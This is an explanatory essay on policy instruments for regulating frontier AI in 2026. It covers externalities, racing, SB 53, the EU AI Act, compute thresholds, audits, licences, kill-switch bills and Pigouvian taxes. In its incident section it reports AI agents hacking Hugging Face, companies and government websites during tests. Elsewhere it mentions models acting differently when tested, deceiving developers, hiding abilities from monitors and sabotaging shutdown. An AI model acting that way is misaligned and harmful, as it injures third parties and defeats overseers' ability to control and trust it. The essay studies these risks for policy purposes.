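# Policy instruments for regulating advanced AI and the obstacles to international agreement on them

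## Why governments may want to regulate advanced AI

Advanced AI, often called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and the stronger ones their developers are trying to build. Unlike software made for one job, such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose model can write computer programs, answer medical questions and, when used as an agent, take a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. A system that counts as advanced this year may be ordinary in two years, so anyone drafting a law on advanced AI has to account for changes in which systems the term covers.

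Developers train these systems by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs become useful. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training at the frontier takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies attempt it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) places most of this work in the United States, followed by China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail them by six to twelve months, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Britain cannot match either country in computing power or number of developers, according to The National's *King Charles leads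 push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Most other governments are no better placed, so the technology they worry about is made by foreign companies.

The speed of AI improvement is easiest to see in computing. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models, tracks the length of the cyber-security tasks that a model can finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length used to double every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This change raises yearly growth from a little under threefold to more than fivefold. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to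 writing most of the code at the major AI companies. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimates that Anthropic's recent progress is about twice as fast as a year earlier, if Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports the estimate correctly. These figures mostly concern software, where a machine can often check whether an answer works, and progress in other fields may well be slower.

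Governments use policy instruments, such as licences, taxes and liability rules, to change what firms or people do. A government also needs a reason to use one on AI developers, because most new products reach the market without a law written specifically for them.

### Why developers might not remove the danger themselves

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the risks of AI by cause. Misuse occurs when people use AI to do harm, such as writing malware or designing a pathogen. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power, come from the spread of AI through society and can arise even when each system works as intended.

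The dangers of advanced AI justify regulation only if developers lack the knowledge or the motive to remove them. There are three independent arguments for thinking they lack at least one.

The argument from external harm, which economists call an externality, runs like this:

1. An AI system can injure people who neither built it nor bought it.
2. The developer pays for only part of that injury.
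3. A firm buys precautions up to the point where they stop saving it money.
4. So the firm leaves out some precautions that would be worth their cost to everyone taken together, and a government can improve matters by requiring them or by charging the firm for the damage.

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs £10 million and prevents £50 million of expected damage, £4 million of which would have fallen on the developer. Skipping the safeguard saves the developer £6 million on balance but costs society as a whole £40 million. The example's weak point is its assumption that the developer would bear so little of the damage, since lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment all make a firm bear some of the harm it causes others. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so the gap between the total damage and the firm's share grows with the size of the disaster.

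Competition gives governments another reason to regulate, even if every developer cares about strangers. A company that spends two extra months on testing loses two months to its rivals. Its restraint reduces the total danger only slightly, because the rivals carry on. Each rival faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so they all move faster than they would if they could count on the others to slow down too. Suppose two firms each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a firm that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both get 1. A rule that made both slow down would give each of them 3.

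Much depends on the value of 4 for racing alone. If a firm thought that winning the race would probably ruin it along with everybody else, that value might drop to 2, and the firm would slow down as soon as it trusted its rival to do the same. Companies would then need reassurance more than compulsion. Disagreements about whether the industry needs a law are sometimes about which of these two games it is in.

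*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) grants that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees without reservation, though Karpf would not trust Amodei to set the pace. Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. According to Amodei, those companies then took much more interest in the practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replies that a company that races to set a good example also gives its competitors a reason to race, and that the example is still not good enough. Both effects are possible, but while competition for recruits could plausibly spread safety practices that take little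 effort, it is a poor way to spread those that delay a company by months.

States face the same choice as firms. A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

A final reason to regulate is that developers know more about their models than customers or governments do. A developer can see how a model behaved in training, which tests it failed and what its agents did on the company's machines. Customers and ministers see only its answers. They cannot easily tell a carefully made model from a carelessly made one, so the market does little to reward care, and the developer has a commercial reason to keep bad results to itself. A government can narrow this gap in knowledge by requiring disclosure or by sending in its own examiners.

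### The incidents of 2026

In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that no model in the Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

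This is a clear case of external harm. OpenAI ran the agents for its own purposes, and Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any of this, had to deal with the break-in. The case also supports the argument from knowledge. Although Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, it could not establish whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI held the records that settled the question. A later case went unresolved because such records were not available. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce found tactics that resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence.

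Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Meta disclosed a breach in August. In September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The four-month gap is consistent with Google having little incentive to volunteer bad news. But a developer may also hold evidence it hasn't read, as Anthropic did. A duty to disclose known incidents would then achieve little without a duty to look for them.

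These cases are probably only weak evidence about racing.

Meta blamed a misconfigured test environment, which can also happen at a company that isn't rushing. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* points out that several of the cases happened while one outside firm, Irregular, was doing the testing, so they are less independent than they may seem. However, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which is hard to attribute to one contractor's mistake.

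In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian government website. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had that breach in mind when he called a similar breach of British government defences "likely, if not inevitable", according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*. The Australian case shows that the argument from external harm also applies between countries. Australia has little say over what an American company tests on its own machines, and an American law would protect Australians only as far as American legislators chose. Governments may also depend on foreign goodwill to learn about the models. In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until after American testing, and Narayan's government had to work with the White House to keep its access.

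The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, is weaker evidence than it first appears. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department took its online services down on 26 November and later confirmed a deliberate attack. Regular payments continued, and the department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* gave no evidence of lost customer data. A week later the department had restored the online platforms for universal credit, the state pension and child maintenance, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. A minister's written answer of 3 December, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), did not estimate the cost.

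Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to the use of AI tools, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating this as a completed forensic finding, and the government has named neither the tools nor the attackers. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But according to the centre, the attackers in the recent cases exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers could not already do, though they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

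If AI mainly makes old attacks easier, a government can respond by repairing its own computers, which requires no law on AI. It can also try to stop developers from providing models that help attackers. *AI cyber threats*, a letter two ministers sent to British businesses in April (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), had warned that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise. Defences help only those who maintain them, so the case for acting on developers is strongest where many potential victims are badly protected.

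Anthropic's delay of its next model bears on the argument from competition. In his 30 November essay, Amodei announced that pre-training, the long first stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and no security or safety incident prompted the decision. Mathur adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

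So a leading company can slow down alone, contrary to the simplest version of the racing argument. But the delay is only six weeks, and Anthropic announced it eleven days after a stock-market flotation that raised $81 billion. Few companies will ever be better able to afford one. Google, meanwhile, had released four new frontier models since mid-October. Amodei called the six weeks a substantial sacrifice in such a close race, and in the same essay he asked for legislation that would bind his competitors. A developer caught in the game described above would ask for that, but so would one that had found a way to hold back its rivals, and the delay alone isn't enough to tell which of these Anthropic is.

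### The case against regulating now

The most serious objection to regulation is that people would lose the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants regulation, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would bring forward a cure for an illness that kills 100,000 people a year, a rule that delays the model by six months would result in 50,000 deaths. Nobody will be able to identify the victims, and no official will lose a job over them, but an official who approves a dangerous model may well lose theirs. Regulators therefore have a standing reason to be too cautious. Delay also holds back cyber defenders. British government pilots with AI have already helped to find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems. The Trump administration also argues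 that a slowdown would let China take the lead.

The usual reply to the objection about delay is that some harms allow no second attempt. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes from which humanity could recover from existential ones from which it could not, and they argue that existential catastrophes call for prevention because nobody can learn from them afterwards. This is a good answer for people who already think such an outcome reasonably likely, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone else. A better, less ambitious reply is that many rules cause hardly any delay. For example, requiring a company to report a break-in within a day does not stop it from developing cures.

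Another objection is that the law already covers these harms. Hacking is a crime, victims of negligence can sue for damages, and regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks have authority over their industries whether or not a firm uses AI. A special statute would add a second set of duties and years of litigation over where each set applies. But hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and quite possibly no employee intended any of the breaches of 2026. TechRadar noted that the companies had yet to face any punishment, but a few months is a short time for a prosecution or a lawsuit, so this does not show a gap in the law. The better reply is that criminal and civil courts mostly act after the damage is done, and deterrence works poorly on a firm that does not expect an accident.

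Rules can also entrench the firms they apply to. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that companies that can afford large legal teams will write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. He added that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but does not discuss the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Legislators often respond by exempting small firms, but a start-up loses that protection as it grows and has to start paying for compliance just when it might begin to threaten the leading firms.

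Karpf shares Le Pogam's suspicion of incumbents but draws the opposite conclusion. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Without public rules, the large companies still set the terms, with less scrutiny. Karpf and Le Pogam could probably agree on most of the facts, but they differ over whether a regulator or a market is easier for a rich company to capture.

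The last objection is that rules become outdated. Suppose a statute takes two years to pass. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every five months, the models in use when the statute takes effect will handle tasks nearly 28 times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Legislators can respond by writing only the aim and the procedure into law and letting an agency set and revise the figures. This is sensible, but it gives more discretion to the officials whom Le Pogam distrusts, so a legislature will struggle to make its rules both adaptable and hard to abuse.

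The objections apply far more to some instruments than to others. Nearly all of them apply to long mandatory delays and fixed technical limits, while the objections to requiring incident reports and access for independent testers are mainly about cost and regulatory capture.

### Four questions that people can answer differently

An argument about whether to "regulate AI" usually contains several disagreements at once. It helps to ask:

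1. Is there a risk?
2. What result should policy aim for?
3. Which instrument would bring that result about?
4. How strict should the instrument be?

Economists call the answer to the last question the instrument's stringency.

The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, which he read to MPs, discusses the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The institute believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. A government can accept this assessment and still have a different top priority from Britain's, such as staying ahead of China.

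Two elected politicians want humans to keep control of AI but propose different ways to ensure it. Burnham warns that AI may soon escape human direction, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives his core principle as humans always retaining control over AI systems. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shares Burnham's fear. Burnham proposes an international agreement under which people can step in when a system goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts check their work. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

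Burnham's approach might allow a company to build such a system if it could satisfy the inspectors, while Casar's would prohibit it. Both already believe that AI is dangerous, so more proof of that would not settle their disagreement. They would need evidence on whether inspection can keep a system under control once it is more capable than the inspectors. The danger of AI and the effectiveness of inspection are not entirely separate questions, because a person's view of the evidence on inspection will also affect how large a risk he sees.

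People who agree on a policy instrument can still disagree about how strict it should be. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to assist with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend. Two weeks is an inconvenience, but three months is about as long as the lead one American developer usually has over the next.

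Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports, and Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He has acknowledged that the world needs to act before the leaders' summit that November, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The principles he has published so far describe a risk and a result, but do not yet specify whether a developer would need a licence, pay a tax or face a limit on what it may train, or at what level any of these should be set.

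## Rules for developers: disclosure, audits and licences

Burnham's principles don't specify what a developer would have to do. A government can do so with instruments of increasing strictness. The mildest is a voluntary commitment, which a company can withdraw. Laws that make developers publish their safety plans and report accidents are stricter, and independent audits, which test whether what a company publishes is true, are stricter still. The strictest is a licence, which a company must have before it trains or releases a model.

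### Voluntary commitments

In a voluntary commitment, a company states publicly how it will build, test or release its models. The government learns only what the company chooses to share and cannot forbid anything. The commitment reduces risk only if it covers something the company would not have done anyway and the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive.

The most prominent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI of any kind. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and will keep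 them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an outside auditor or evaluator, and both report to an independent committee of the board.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord by hiring a lenient auditor to confirm that weak controls work as intended.

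An older voluntary scheme is even harder to judge, because outsiders have not seen its terms and so cannot tell whether companies are keeping to them. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Three months later, a coalition of advocates was still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

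Anthropic's pledge to pause training is the best test of whether a developer will keep a promise that goes against its own commercial interests. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

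Anthropic also argued that some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from a hostile state, are beyond any single company. This is plausible, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already suggested that developers would need help from intelligence agencies to do this. At the time, no company even had security that would probably keep out criminal gangs.

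Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause was again the racing argument. A company that pauses whatever its rivals do will fall behind them. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy. Yet nine months after dropping the pledge, it chose to delay its next model, at a time when it was arguably ahead. The company was still willing to slow down, but outsiders no longer had its assurance that it would do so when behind, which is when they would most want one.

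Defenders of voluntary commitments can answer that they are quick and often serve as drafts for a law. Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI and Google soon published similar ones, and California made such policies compulsory for large developers two years after Anthropic's. The accord could also become law, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress is slower, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus there on which core ideas could make it into final legislation. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, and that could matter in a lawsuit.

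### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

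Such a law gives officials a good deal of information but no power to stop a model. They can punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives its promises a legal force they previously lacked. A developer may still rewrite its framework under SB 53, and so could drop a pledge to pause, but it must publish the change and its justification within 30 days.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *Mapping AI Policy*, by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the two statutes as the beginnings of a de facto national standard.

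The EU AI Act covers more developers than California's SB 53 and sets higher maximum fines. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test them, reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the weights. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

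Disclosure makes a model safer only if somebody reads what is published and can act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, expects several groups to do so. Consumers could choose more carefully, and regulators with existing powers could use incident reports to discover harms that nobody predicted. The report also calls for protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, because a company's own account will be incomplete.

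SB 53 defines a reportable incident too narrowly. The law probably would not have obliged OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI accident of the law's first year. All but one of the definition's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation at the time.

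Critics can also object that a published framework can be accurate and meet every legal requirement yet give readers almost no useful information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain why better drafting will not fix this: many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential, and the rest often take an expert to interpret. In defence of disclosure, Bommasani and colleagues argue that it imposes little burden and produces evidence for stricter rules. This is a good argument as long as legislators do return to examine the evidence.

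Congress may also override the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), one of its sponsors published a summary on 19 November of a version that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but the matching bill text has not appeared. In February the White House also told the leader of Utah's Senate that a transparency bill by a fellow Republican was "unfixable", and the bill died there after clearing a state House committee without dissent.

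### Deciding who has to comply

Few people want a student with a laptop to file a safety framework. Legislators usually exclude small projects with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a developer can estimate it in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

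The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

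These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so this one would face the Act's heavier duties. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP in SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the failed Utah bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The model's training compute is only 36% of that. Its developer would have to train it on nearly 42 trillion tokens before any of the American rules applied.

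Rules based on compute use it as a proxy for what a model can do. Belfield accepts that it would be more direct to regulate capabilities themselves, but developers often discover these only after training, or even after release. Compute can be known earlier, and because it is expensive, a high threshold exempts most of the industry.

The proxy works only while more compute reliably means more capability and developers can't get the same result with less compute. Belfield says better algorithms and distributed training would weaken his case. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 10^26 FLOP this year would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely above the European line. In three years it would fall below both lines, and the legal duties would no longer apply even though the model would be just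 as dangerous.

Two other techniques make training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Developers also let a finished model work on a question for longer, which can improve the answer without adding to training compute. The simple formula for training compute fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. SB 53 may still account for this technique, because it counts compute that a developer uses after the original training run.

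A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as hardware gets cheaper, models that are no longer advanced will cross it. Belfield therefore expects the threshold to rise over time. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead, covering systems whose training would use more than $100 million of computing at current American cloud prices. When prices fall, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of computing allowed below the threshold rises without an amendment.

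American legislators often add a revenue test. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing, even one that may be training a very capable model. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and recommend that governments be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. That seems right, because a threshold is most useful for choosing which developers to examine first. The EU uses its threshold this way. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

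### Audits

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. The developer has to give auditors access to its training records, model internals and board papers, and let them interview staff. A regulator can learn from the audit whether the developer's account is true, but it can forbid something only if another law lets it act on the findings.

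The proposal covers the whole company as well as its products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released, so an examination of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. An auditor of the whole company would also have asked how it isolates its tests and who reads the logs. Anthropic's late discovery of its own break-ins shows why the question about logs matters, and answering it requires no major scientific advance.

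Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this plain:

- At the first level, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and take less on trust.
- The third requires still more access and fewer assumptions.
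- At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Nobody can yet carry out audits at the upper two levels, so the auditors whom the accord's signatories are due to hire this month will be unable to rule out that a company is misleading them.

Even a competent auditor may not be independent. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict one loses customers. Accounting has had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron, the American energy company that collapsed the following year, than from auditing its books. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron's collapse. Brundage works for an institute that campaigns for compulsory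 audits, but the proposals would also burden auditors.

SB 813, a California bill of 2025, proposed as introduced that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in court in return. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol. SB 813 carries the greater risk, because certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and the scheme would depend on the state's willingness to shut down lenient certifiers. The EU relies less on private firms, since the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

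The case against certifying a model as safe is strong, because nobody knows how to measure safety. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A clean audit could therefore do harm by reassuring people. The case is much weaker against audits of narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, left out bad results or stored the weights as securely as it claims. Even those answers go out of date within days or weeks when the system changes, so Brundage and colleagues want them to expire automatically once their assumptions fail.

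### Licences

Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it acts. Belfield describes how governments could introduce it gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval to start. The application could include a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already have to write safety cases. There would be a second check before release, when the regulator could demand more tests or safeguards on the basis of independent evaluations.

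A release licence can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it comes too late if the model escapes or attacks somebody during testing, as happened at Hugging Face. Requiring a licence for training would let the regulator act early enough, but it would have to decide before anyone has seen the model, based on compute and forecasts.

None of the American and European measures described here requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, though the EU can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release. The Chinese system is closer to a release licence. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, although officials have concentrated on political and social content.

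A licence can reduce risk only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model, and critics doubt that it can. For example, suppose developers apply to release 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. The regulator's tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 10% of the time. On average, the regulator will refuse 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about two in three refusals will be mistakes.

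If each wrongful refusal costs society £1 billion and each dangerous release would have cost £100 billion, licensing saves £90 billion at a cost of £1.9 billion. If a dangerous release would have cost only £2 billion, licensing saves £1.8 billion, which is less than it costs. People who expect catastrophe and people who expect ordinary accidents can therefore agree about how good the tests are and still disagree about licensing. Preventive rules also require officials to predict the harm, as *Mapping AI Policy* points out, and risk being too broad.

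Belfield answers the doubters by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the company cannot make a convincing case, the training run does not go ahead, and the regulator need not prove that the model is dangerous. He adds that sharing risk assessments would be no great burden, since developers already make them before expensive runs. That is true of the paperwork, but the main burden is delay. A refusal or a long review can use up a company's entire lead, so developers will press hard for quick approvals.

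Licensing also works only on developers whom the regulator can reach. Belfield suggests allowing access to advanced chips only for developers who comply, so enforcement would depend on controlling hardware.

### Powers to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the American government intervene after a model's release without approving each model beforehand. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to systems that meet the $100 million computing test and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down these systems, and would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order the operator to slow or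 shut down a system. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could trigger an order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its abilities from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials would have to match the order to the danger and could begin by restricting access or disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order, since the bill gives the department no direct access to the company's servers.

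In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He is probably right about speed, as an attack can be over in hours. But a company that keeps a working off switch can use it without waiting for an order, so his objection about speed does not apply to that part of the bill. A more serious limit is that a switch works only on computers the company controls, so the developer could not shut down a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

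The bill might also not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies only to systems offered to outside users and only to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. In September Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. He worried that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The cost and revenue tests in the House bill largely address that concern.

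In late November the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, it lapses, and he would have to reintroduce it in the new House, where he will hold the fourth-highest post in the Democratic majority.

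## Taxes, tradable permits, liability and insurance

Licences and shutdown orders require officials to judge particular models. A government can avoid some of that work by charging developers for the risks they create and letting them decide which precautions are worth the cost. Taxes and tradable permits charge for risk in advance, while liability makes the developer pay after an accident. Compulsory insurance replaces that possible payment with a regular premium. Someone still has to quantify the risk, and the instruments differ mainly in who does this and when.

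### Taxes

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to other people. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a factory's smoke costs society money that the factory never pays.

Suppose a developer wants to run a hacking test that is worth £3 million to it but would do an expected £5 million of damage to strangers. It would run the test if untaxed, but a tax equal to the expected damage would lead it to cancel the test or make it safer. If it can isolate the test machines for £1 million, and isolation cuts the expected damage to £500,000, the tax falls to the same amount and the test still earns £1.5 million. The official who sets the tax does not need to know that isolation is possible or what it costs.

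Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a corrective tax should be close to the marginal external cost, which is the extra harm to others from one more unit of the taxed activity. To find that figure for AI, a regulator would have to know which activity causes the harm, how likely and how large the harm is, and how much each precaution reduces it. The regulator should also deduct from the tax whatever the developer already expects to pay in court.

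For catastrophic risks, Faivre and Cen call these quantities "inherently speculative". If a disaster would cost £1 trillion and a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the right tax on the run is £1 million. If the chance is one in a thousand, the right tax is £1 billion. Informed people's estimates of the chance differ by at least a factor of a thousand, and there is no record of past disasters to settle the disagreement.

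A tax also needs a base, the thing the government taxes. Faivre and Cen want a base that officials can verify and the taxpayer can reduce. Computing power meets both conditions, but a developer can use less of it without being any more careful. In the example above, a developer that isolated its test machines would still owe the same tax on computing. Other bases have problems too. A tax on the text that customers buy from a model does not cover the model's training, and a tax on rented computing encourages the largest companies to build their own data centres.

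The AI taxes American politicians have proposed mostly have aims other than safety. Virginia's legislators approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, and a bill from Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. A company would not owe less under either tax if it tested its models more carefully.

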